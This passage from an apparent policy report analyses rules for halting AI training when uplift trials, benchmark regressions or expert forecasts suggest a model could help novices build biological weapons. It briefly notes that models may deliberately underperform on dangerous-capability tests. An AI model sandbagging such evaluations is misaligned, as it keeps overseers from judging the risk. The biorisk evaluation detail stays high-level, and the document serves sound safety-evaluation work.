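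Shortening the lag also narrows the margin. A company that objects to a trigger of 1.19 can get one of 2.67 by waiting for each result instead of training through the trial. If it doesn't want to wait, it can pay for faster trials so that it finishes fewer generations before each result. Requiring one of these steps before raising the trigger seems fairer than letting the company set it as if it trained more slowly.

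A halt rule could use a low trigger to start a larger trial and a higher one to stop training. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest thresholds that bring graduated oversight, such as a mandatory review when uplift exceeds a set ratio. Using two triggers would prevent many needless halts, but the larger trial takes time. If the company finished one more model during that trial, a low trigger of 1.78 would have to fall to 1.19 to give the same protection. Alternatively, the company could suspend training until the larger trial's results are in, so that a harmless model would lead to a delay of a few months instead of an open-ended halt.

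## Extrapolating from smaller models and unfinished training runs

The safety margin a company needs depends on how fast uplift grows from one model to the next, which the company must estimate before it trains the next model. It could run trials on several existing models of different ability, fit a curve of uplift against capability, and extend the curve to the planned model. Under a halt rule based on this curve, the company would not start the training run if the predicted uplift reached the danger level.

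To draw the curve, the company needs a measure of capability that it knows in advance. Computing power is the obvious choice, because the company decides how much to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with 1, 3 and 9 units of computing power have uplift ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9. Each tripling multiplies uplift by about 1.25, so a planned model with 27 units should reach about 2.4. This assumes that only the amount of computing power changes. Training methods also improve every year, so the company would have to adjust for them, as Anthropic tried to do in 2023 with its measure of effective compute.

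The company could test its older products, which cost nothing extra but differ from the planned model in their data and training methods. It could also train smaller versions of the planned model using the same data and methods. Versions with 1%, 3% and 10% of the planned model's computing power would together use 14% as much as the full run. But the smallest might be too weak to help anyone, and a lack of uplift in those models would give little idea of the scale at which uplift would begin.

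### One arm for each model

Researchers can test several models in one trial by randomly assigning a separate group of participants, called an arm, to each. Testing four models in separate trials, each with its own control group, takes eight groups, while a single trial with a shared control group takes five. The METR researcher's point about fixed costs applies here, because every arm uses the same task, ethics approval and graders, so a fifth model would add only the cost of its own participants.

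A shared control group also makes the shape of the curve more reliable. Suppose two model groups score 0.50 and 0.60 and the control group scores 0.25, so the uplift ratios are 2.0 and 2.4. If the control group had scored 0.30 by chance, the ratios would have been 1.67 and 2.0. The second model's uplift is 1.2 times the first's in both cases. Chance variation in a shared control group moves the whole curve up or down but doesn't change the growth rate, whereas separate control groups move each point independently.

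### Anthropic's uplift ratios

The best public data for such a curve come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the testing of each model. In one planning trial, biologists with doctorates wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported results for three models. Later cards added Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, giving their critical failures but no uplift ratio.

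| Model | Uplift ratio | Average critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 4.3 |

The three ratios rise steadily, but they are too few to forecast the next model's uplift precisely. If each model counts as one step and uplift grows by a constant factor, the best fit is growth by a factor of 1.22 per step, which puts the next model at about 2.5. The standard 95% prediction interval runs from 0.25 to 25. It is this wide because fitting a line takes two parameters, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter around it.

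The top of that interval is also impossible. A ratio of 1.97 and a score of 0.668 imply that the control group scored about 0.34. A perfect protocol scores 1, so the ratio cannot exceed about 3. The curve would have to flatten near that limit however dangerous the models became, and a halt rule with a danger level of 4 would never trigger in this trial.

Each ratio is also uncertain. The Opus 4.5 trial had ten people with the model and 11 without it. Assuming individual scores typically vary by 0.15 around their group's average, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.97 is about 1.5 to 2.6, which easily includes Opus 4's 1.82. Participants had four days for the task in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, so Anthropic divided each model's score by that of its own control group. This is the fairest choice available, but the control groups' implied scores, about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.34,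 differ enough to change the slope.

The other planning trials, on acquiring a biological weapon, show how much the growth rate depends on which numbers go into it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety work, gives the group sizes as 8 to 10. Sonnet 3.7's two results, 2.1 and 1.5, come from these trials, and the later one also produced the 2.5 for Opus 4. There are then three estimates of the growth from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4:

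| Comparison | Growth in uplift |
|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition, using the earlier Sonnet 3.7 result | 1.19 |
| Virus reconstruction | 1.38 |
| Weapon acquisition, both models in the later trial | 1.67 |

The 1.67 is the most trustworthy measure of growth on the acquisition task because both models were in the same trial. But Vaccaro and colleagues report that the later trial's result for Sonnet 3.7 was not statistically significant. If uplift grew by a factor of 1.67 again, Opus 4's successor would have an uplift of about 4.2. With a factor of 1.19, it would be about 3.0. The hypothetical danger level of 4 is between these two estimates, so whether the company could train a new model would depend on which of the two measurements of Sonnet 3.7 was used.

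Later models did not follow the trend. In the virus trial, people with Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, below the 0.61 that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in the same card. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, which may explain some of the gap. In a separate trial of creative biology, both models roughly doubled scores, with no significant difference between them. The 0.61 is puzzling because the Opus 4.5 card had reported 0.668 for that model. If the control group's score stayed the same, the lower figure would cut the uplift ratio from 1.97 to 1.80 and eliminate the growth since Opus 4.

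Mythos Preview then did better than either, with its group averaging 4.3 critical failures. A line through all five averages predicts about 3.2 for the next model, but the 95% interval runs from zero to about seven, which would be worse than Opus 4.6. The five averages clearly show that help with this task has improved considerably since Sonnet 3.7, but they are much weaker evidence about the next model. Anthropic reported the same average for Opus 4.6 as in the earlier card, so it probably reused that group's results instead of randomly assigning people to the two models at the same time.

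Anthropic also changed its warning level while the models were improving. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it had registered that an uplift above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5's uplift fell just short, at 1.97. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the threshold for critical failures to 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic had reason to make the change, having called the original levels highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. But a developer using a halt rule based on a curve would need to fix the level before knowing where the next point would fall.

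For more recent models there are judgments instead of ratios. Anthropic considers Sonnet 5's uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons "limited", and is uncertain how much it would speed up people who already have the expertise. It also warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but these are different people, so the two statements don't belong on one curve. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations. Larger groups and a task that stays the same would improve the curve more than any better fitting method.

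### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Developers routinely use small training runs to predict the training loss of larger ones. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls in a regular way as developers add computing power and data. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and companies use them to choose the design of a large run from a series of smaller ones. However, the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement could come from slightly better grammar everywhere or from a new ability to find errors in a laboratory protocol.

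Around 2022, researchers reported that some abilities, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, were almost absent in small models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. If dangerous abilities behaved like this, a curve through smaller models would stay flat and give no warning before a dangerous model was trained. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that much of the abruptness came from how researchers scored the tests. A test that gives a point only for a completely correct answer will show no progress while a model gets steadily better at each step, then a sudden jump once the model gets nearly every step right.

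Anthropic's virus trial shows how this applies to uplift. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 18 critical failures is equally likely and independent of the others. An average number of failures then implies a probability that a protocol has none:

| Average critical failures | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 9.57 (Sonnet 3.7) | About 1 in 850,000 |
| 5.8 (Opus 4.5) | About 1 in 1,100 |
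| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | About 1 in 140 |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's revised threshold) | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

From Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview, the average number of failures fell by more than five, yet a trial that counted only flawless protocols would probably have recorded zero every time. A further fall of about three and a half would raise the chance of a flawless protocol from under 1% to 40%. An extrapolated curve should therefore use a graded measure, such as failures or completed steps, which changes gradually enough to give warning. Converting that measure into a chance of complete success is uncertain, because real mistakes are not independent and a skilled person may spot the model's mistakes.

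Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has appeared before and continue it in the same way. After reading "Dr Okafor", a model with this ability will predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Dr". In Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints, a graded measure of induction rose from 0.02 to 9.7 between two neighbouring checkpoints. Partial credit would not have smoothed out that jump, though more frequent checkpoints might have shown a steep slope.

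### Warning signs during a run

Howe's more useful result is that this jump has a warning sign. Before a model learns induction, it usually forms a simpler component that attends to the previous word or word fragment. Howe trained 30 very small models that were identical except for their random starting values. The component appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. Ranking the models by when the component appeared gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by when they learned induction. The training loss gave nearly the same order but only 50 steps of warning, which is too few to be much of a forecast.

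To check the warning sign for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The sign appeared in none of them. Howe then built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for another reason, and there the sign appeared in all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in the model's behaviour on repeated text, removed the false alarms.

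The amount of warning changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much a model adjusts at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. But the warning came a roughly constant proportion of the way to the moment when the ability appeared, about 84%. Howe fixed this rule in advance and tested it on five new models trained with a new setting, and the ability appeared within the forecast range for all five.

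If the same proportion held for a dangerous ability that appeared on the last day of a four-month run, the warning would come about 19 days earlier. Nineteen days is too short for a wet-lab trial but long enough to stop the run. However, the proportion comes from models that a single author trained on one consumer graphics card. Howe also lists several reasons why the method is not ready for frontier models. Most worrying abilities have no known warning sign. A company usually trains a frontier model once, so it has no similar runs to calibrate the forecast and no blocked versions to check for false alarms. Any change in the training recipe could also make the calibration wrong.

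The lack of known warning signs is probably the hardest of these problems. Induction is one of the best-understood abilities in language models, but nobody has identified the components that help a model diagnose a failed virus culture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, treats forecasting a model's behaviour as one of the safety uses of studying how it learns. But it also warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. Howe mentions related work that forecasts larger models' abilities from smaller ones, which is closer to what a halt rule needs before a run begins.

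### Testing a checkpoint

A company can also extrapolate within a single run, by giving trial participants a checkpoint and using the results to estimate the finished model's uplift. A checkpoint from base training doesn't reliably follow instructions, reason at length or use tools such as search. Beginners would struggle with it, so a trial would show little uplift even if the model already had most of the relevant knowledge. The company would need to give a copy of the checkpoint at least a short version of post-training before the trial.

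Such a copy would probably still understate the final model's abilities, because two weeks of post-training would miss some of the improvement from the full process. Developers also usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of base training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from halfway is normally worse than a finished model trained with the same computing power. Occasionally, a checkpoint can overstate the final model's abilities instead. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction ability late in training, so a trial on an earlier checkpoint could have overstated that ability in the final version.

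Anthropic already runs trials on unfinished models. Because trials take longer than benchmarks, it gave participants in its Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview trials an earlier version of the model with the safeguards removed. It then compared benchmark scores to check that the earlier version had similar risk-relevant capabilities to the released one. This is reasonable, but the check weakens as models approach the top of the benchmarks. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic said its automated tests for the higher biology threshold were largely saturated. Two versions can both get nearly everything right on a saturated test and still differ in how much they help a person.

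Whether a trial can finish in time depends on when the company takes the checkpoint. Suppose a run has four months of base training and two of post-training, and the company needs half a month to turn a checkpoint into a usable assistant. A planning trial then takes another half month. A wet-lab trial takes three months if the team reports only the primary outcome, or eight if it takes as long as Active Site's did.

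| Trial | Result from a checkpoint at month 1 | Result from a checkpoint at month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Month 2 | Month 3 |
| Wet-lab trial, primary outcome only | Month 4.5 | Month 5.5 |
| Wet-lab trial, eight months | Month 9.5 | Month 10.5 |

A planning trial can therefore stop base training with one or two months to go. Results from the quick wet-lab trial arrive after the base model exists, so they could stop only the post-training, and the company would have to guard or delete a complete base model. Results from the eight-month trial arrive after the whole run is over. The quick wet-lab trial could finish before base training ended only if it tested a checkpoint from the first two weeks, when the model had used an eighth of its planned computing power. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the previous year's largest model used a fifth of that planned computing power.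 Testing that model would be easier and could begin much earlier, though it would not reveal the effect of any new training methods.

The company could also pause the run at the checkpoint and use the chips for something else until the trial result arrived. The run would take longer, but the trial would no longer have to finish before training did. A pause of a few weeks for a planning trial would resemble the interruptions OpenAI accepted in 2026, while a pause of several months for laboratory work would cost much more.

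The most practical design may be a planning trial that combines both ideas. The company could take checkpoints after 10%, 20% and 40% of base training, put each through the same short post-training, and give each to a separate arm, with one shared control group. In a four-month run, the 40% checkpoint would be ready around day 48 and the result could arrive around day 78, about two thirds of the way through. The company would then have to extrapolate the curve from 40% to 100% of the computing power, a factor of 2.5, with the same data and methods throughout.

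The groups would have to be larger than Anthropic's. If participants averaged 0.50 with one checkpoint and 0.60 with the next, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 as before, a trial would need 35 to 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten per group, the chance would be about 30%. Four groups of 35 to 40 would total roughly 150 people, about as many as Active Site recruited, but each would be needed for days instead of eight weeks. The design would measure only planning, and it would still miss an ability that appeared in the last 60% of the run or during the full post-training.

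## Estimating uplift from benchmark scores

A planning trial on checkpoints would need roughly 150 people for each training run. A benchmark needs no participants, and a developer can run one on a new model or a checkpoint within days. If benchmark scores predicted uplift well enough, a company could estimate how much a model would help people before anyone had used it.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores with a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. They would fit the formula to the results of past trials.

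### The regression

They write the formula like this:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio that a trial would find, and BM₁ to BMₙ are the model's scores on n public benchmarks. Each weight β is the change in uplift when the score on that benchmark rises by one unit and the other scores stay the same. Researchers would estimate the weights from models that have both benchmark scores and a trial result. The formula also needs a constant, because a model that scores zero on every benchmark should have an uplift of 1 (no help), but without a constant the formula gives 0.

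Suppose past trials give this formula for uplift, with invented numbers: U = 1 + 1.5 × (virology benchmark score) + 0.5 × (protocol benchmark score). A model that scores 40% and 60% has a forecast uplift of 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.9. If its successor scores 52% and 70%, the forecast is 2.13.

Under the proposal, researchers would run human trials only as spot checks and when a forecast crosses a level set in advance. If that level were 2, only the second model would need a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues expect each kind of danger to need its own benchmarks. For biology, they suggest combining graduate-level exams with a measure of how reliably the model follows instructions.

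The proposal has two gaps as a halt rule. First, Vaccaro and colleagues describe the forecast as a tool for minor new versions of a model, whereas a halt rule is mainly about large new models, which may score higher than any model in the data. Second, a forecast above the set level only starts a trial. If training continues in the meantime, the result arrives as late as it would have without the forecast. A forecast above that level would therefore have to pause training, and the trial would then confirm the halt or lift it.

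### How many trials the regression needs

A regression that predicts uplift from two benchmark scores has three coefficients to estimate, including the constant. Three trial results are enough to calculate them, but the formula would then fit the data perfectly, leaving no way to estimate its error from those results. A common rule of thumb in statistics is ten observations for each predictor, which would mean testing 20 models. The 95% margin around a forecast is at least 12.7 times the regression's estimated typical error with four results, and a little over twice that error with 20.

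Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Only five of them report uplift ratios, nine in total. Those ratios come from four different tasks, so they don't belong in one regression. The largest group is the four ratios from Anthropic's trials on acquiring a biological weapon. They cover only three models, because Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice and got different results. A model has only one set of benchmark scores, so no formula based on those scores can produce both results.

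There is even less data from laboratories. The Active Site trial provides no data point because its participants used whichever models they liked, so no single set of scores corresponds to the result. The Los Alamos pilot tested one model, but with only ten people. A clear result on Active Site's tasks would take a group of 350 beginners for each model. Testing 20 models this way would take a laboratory like Active Site's about seven years of uninterrupted sessions, not counting control groups. Planning trials are more practical. Twenty groups of 40 people would need 800 participants for a few days each, and some groups could use older models that are still available.

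### The Virology Capabilities Test and the wet lab

The most cited benchmark in this debate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by SecureBio and others. It asks how to fix problems in virology experiments, and many questions include images. Each question has several statements, and the test gives credit only for choosing all the correct ones and none of the others, which makes it hard even for specialists. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

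Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only VCT questions more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as the virologists. METR adds that o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities.

Active Site chose the models for its wet-lab trial, including o3, partly because of their VCT scores. The trial found no significant effect on the primary outcome. A rule to halt training once a model outscored experts on the VCT would have stopped training in the spring of 2025, because of models that turned out to give beginners modest help at most.

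Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations besides beginners' trouble judging the models' answers. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, so they differ from the questions a beginner would ask, and the participants may have been poor at getting help from the models. Some participants hardly used the models and others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) with them, but the heavy users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

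However, the trial is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it looks. Its results are also consistent with an uplift of 2, so they would not have contradicted a regression that forecast that figure for these models. The trial does rule out the idea that expert-level answers turn beginners into experts within eight weeks.

### Uplift on computer-based tasks

The trial by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing the link directly, because its participants answered benchmark questions themselves. Ten people from fields such as English and film worked on written questions for two months, alternating between having models and only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the VCT.

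| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Models made no difference on the last task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the published paper that described the method. If so, much of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding knowledge, and it would shrink for anyone who already had the right paper. The result for this task is also less reliable because its instructions contained an error.

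On the VCT, the novices with models scored higher than the experts, who scored 22.2%. The novices had an advantage because they could spend up to an hour and a half on each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues describe their headline result of 4.16 as a gain in accuracy but label its confidence interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in two groups. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. If a halt rule set the danger level at 4, these models would count as dangerous by the odds ratio but not by the ratio of success rates, so the rule has to specify which one it uses.

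A ratio of 3.5 is still far above the invented trigger of 2.67 for a safety margin of one generation, whereas Active Site's 1.42 is far below it. The two trials ran at about the same time, and both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so models with similar benchmark scores gave an uplift of 3.5 on a computer and 1.42 in a laboratory. A regression therefore has to predict uplift for one kind of task at a time. Only planning trials are likely to be plentiful, and weights fitted to them would have greatly overestimated the uplift in the laboratory.

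Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the novices with models scored 25.3% and the models alone 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. Most novices tried to check the models' output, and those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. The novices did better than the best model alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects, where they scored 27.8% and the model 21.1%.

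People will probably get better at using models, and a trigger level should account for this. A trial measures how much a model helps beginners today, and a regression fitted to old trials builds the same lack of skill into its forecasts. The model's own score is a rough guide to the help available. If o3 alone scores about 44% on the VCT, twice the experts' result, and novices with only the internet score 5.1%, then a novice who always copied o3 would have an uplift of more than 8, compared with 5.4 in the trial. This calculation is rough because the question sets were not identical. A cautious rule could compare the higher figure with its trigger, at least for tasks that end with an answer on a screen.

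### The test for a surrogate outcome

Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. The outcome they care about, such as death, may take years to observe, so they sometimes measure a quicker "surrogate outcome", such as blood pressure. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict test that requires a surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the real outcome should then not depend on who had the treatment.

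Heart drugs show how relying on a surrogate can go wrong. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, the number of extra beats, but killed patients in another way.

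In an uplift trial, the treatment is access to a model and the real outcome is success in the laboratory. A benchmark score is an even more distant substitute for the real outcome than a patient's heartbeat is in a drug trial, because researchers measure it on the model and not on the person, as when they test a drug in a dish. The novice's own score on a planning task, which Zhang and colleagues measured, is closer to the heartbeat measurement.

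Planning scores probably fail Prentice's test, which would require two beginners with equally good plans to be equally likely to succeed at the bench even if only one of them could use a model. During the experiment, the one with the model can ask why the cells are dying or upload a photograph of them. Planning scores don't measure this help, or the effect of any bad advice the model may give at that stage.

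The Active Site trial has a small example of a surrogate pointing the wrong way. In the DNA assembly task, more people in the model group than in the internet group reached each tracked step except the last, which slightly fewer of them completed. Judging by partial progress would have led to the conclusion that models helped. The difference in completion was well within chance, so this does not show that models did harm, whereas the heart drugs did.

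Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a much looser standard for a related problem, predicting results on a dangerous task from results on a harmless stand-in. The stand-in should explain at least a quarter of the variation in results that researchers did not use to fit the prediction. That would be a weak basis for stopping a training run, because a predictor that explains a quarter of the variation reduces the typical forecast error by only about 13%.

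A surrogate that fails Prentice's test can still be of some use in a halt rule if it errs in only one direction. Righetti treats a poor score as reassuring and a high one as ambiguous, as do Ho and Berg. A low forecast could then justify continuing without a trial, and a high one could justify pausing for a trial, but not a permanent halt.

### Saturated benchmarks

This use depends on some models still getting low scores. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that nearly all the public benchmarks had saturated, meaning that models had passed the experts and approached the top score. The main exception was the VCT. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a SecureBio researcher also calls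 many of these tests "pretty much saturated".

Scores on the VCT now seem to be levelling off as well, though well short of 100%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the OpenAI model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open models on the 107 questions without images in a newer version of the test. The best scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts. Two successive generations of Moonshot AI's Kimi models both scored 50.5%. On the 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the five leading models were within one point of each other.

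Researchers can't estimate a benchmark's weight when the models all score about the same on it. In the invented formula, the gap between 50.5% and 56.4% changes the forecast uplift by 0.09, and chance alone could produce a gap that size on 107 questions. Some models may still help people more than others even when their scores are similar. In Anthropic's virus reconstruction trial, the average number of critical failures roughly halved between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview.

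Saturation also caps the forecast. With perfect scores on both benchmarks, the invented formula gives an uplift of 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. If the danger level is 4, the forecast can never reach it, however capable the model is.

Scores can also be too low, because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. In another pre-release test, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two of its benchmarks, but scored higher than the other models on the questions they answered. A regression for a halt rule therefore needs scores from versions without safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models may deliberately underperform on tests. A company could also get a low score by making little effort to get the best out of its model, and it would have more reason to do so if a high score stopped its training run.

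### Recalibrating with periodic trials

Each of the six-monthly trials that METR proposes would supply a measured uplift to compare with the regression's forecast. Suppose the regression forecasts 1.9 for a model and the trial finds 2.6. Until there is enough data to refit the weights, the researchers could multiply every forecast by 2.6 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.37. A model with an uncorrected forecast of 1.5 would then have a forecast of 2.05, just above the level of 2 at which a pause begins. A single trial also has a wide uncertainty interval, so a downward correction, which would allow more training, should need stronger evidence.

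Every trial should also include one model from the previous trial. If that model's uplift has risen from 1.4 to 1.7, either people have become better at using it or something about the trial has changed, since the model itself is the same. Without this comparison, researchers would credit the whole increase in uplift between trials to the newer models and give benchmark scores too much weight when estimating uplift.

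When a benchmark saturates, researchers can replace it without repeating past trials. They can run the new benchmark on every model from those trials and pair the scores with the measured uplift. This works only if somebody has kept the old models, and companies regularly withdraw them. A halt rule could require companies to preserve any model used in a trial.

METR estimates that the VCT benchmark cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial. It also notes that models beat most benchmarks within months. A benchmark that needs replacing every year may be no cheaper than a regular trial, though it still produces results much sooner.

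Companies would have to fix the thresholds before they saw the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, asks developers to state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability. It also asks them to report their predictions about near-term performance and how much time they allowed for interpreting results before release. For a regression, companies would have to publish the formula, the benchmarks and the level that pauses training, all before the run begins.

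Recalibration can't remove the evidence lag, because the models in each trial are already several months old when the results come out. A new frontier model may score higher than any of them, and the formula's accuracy in that range is unknown. The safest rule would be to rely on a low forecast only if the model's scores fall within the range covered by past trials. Any model that scored higher would need its own trial before the company trained a larger one, even if its forecast uplift was low.

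## Expert forecasts made before training

A regression on benchmark scores needs at least a checkpoint to test. Before training begins, the only evidence of how much the finished model would help a beginner is what people expect. A forecast has no evidence lag, and a halt based on one before training leaves no checkpoints to guard. The weakness of forecasts is their accuracy, which researchers can check by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

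### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

The obvious forecasters are specialists in biology and biosecurity, but superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, could also contribute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes specialists as the most valid source but scarce, and superforecasters as a partial substitute. The participants left open whether superforecasters can judge how much a model's ability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

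AI models can also forecast. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economics experiments and found small errors in their forecasts on 1,459 questions from 36 papers. A halt rule would also need a forecast of a planned trial's result, but for a model unlike any that people have tested. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. The institute now has four models forecast catastrophic risks every week. At launch, two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so a halt rule that relied on them would use those companies' own models to make forecasts about their next training runs.

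Forecasters need a question that a later event can settle. A rule could require them to estimate what share of beginners would complete Active Site's core tasks with the planned model, and what share would do so with only the internet. Asking for both shares makes it possible to see which one they got wrong.

Forecasts of the probability of a disaster are closer to what people care about, but they depend heavily on the wording and the panel. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The experts still put weapons and cyberattacks above 10% when they assumed cost-effective protections. Many risk frameworks classify a 10% risk over five years as "intolerable". Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute put the risk of a major human-caused epidemic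 at about 0.3% a year, or 1.5% over five years. The questions cover different harms, but under a rule that halted training at 10%, only the first study would have triggered a halt.

### Which probability should trigger a halt

The trigger probability depends on how much harm would come from missing a dangerous model or from halting a safe one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the harm from missing a dangerous model in one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. It starts from the number of people with various levels of training, then estimates how many could make the virus, how many of those would escape detection, how many would try, and how often an attack would become an epidemic.

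Suppose a randomised trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make influenza, and models could also help write satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimates that, without further protections, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

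If a year-long halt cost society $20 billion in lost benefits, it would be worthwhile whenever the forecast probability of crossing that threshold exceeded 20%. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates, and their medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, which would double the trigger to 40%. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. At the top of that range the trigger would be below 2%, and at the bottom no forecast would justify a halt. The calculation helps identify which assumptions people disagree about, but it can't determine the trigger.

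### Forecasts of the Active Site result

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before the Active Site result was known. Active Site had approached the institute in August 2025, when its trial was already running. The forecasters were therefore predicting the effect of finished models with public benchmark scores, which is easier than predicting the effect of a model not yet trained.

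The experts forecast the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. Each ratio below is the second column divided by the first, so it only approximates the uplift a typical forecaster expected.

| Forecasters | Internet only | AI models and internet | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
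| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated both success rates, and the error was much larger for participants with models. At a 27% success rate, about 21 of the 77 people would have succeeded, but only four did. Even the superforecasters' 16% is above the 95% interval for four successes in 77, which ends at about 13%. Hong and colleagues had also overestimated success when they planned the trial's size.

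Parry and colleagues suggest that skill at forecasting may matter more here than knowledge of virology, but they call the differences between groups noisy, and none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The ranking partly reverses for uplift, the measure a halt rule would use. The virologists' forecasts of success rates were the least accurate, but they expected beginners to do well with or without a model, and their implied uplift of 1.3 is the closest to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42. With the invented trigger of 1.78, a rule based on the superforecasters' figures would have halted training, and one based on the virologists' would not.

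The trial showed that the forecasters were wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but it could not rule out the uplift ratios their forecasts implied. Those ratios all fall inside the trial's wide interval for uplift, which reached 2.62.

### How views changed afterwards

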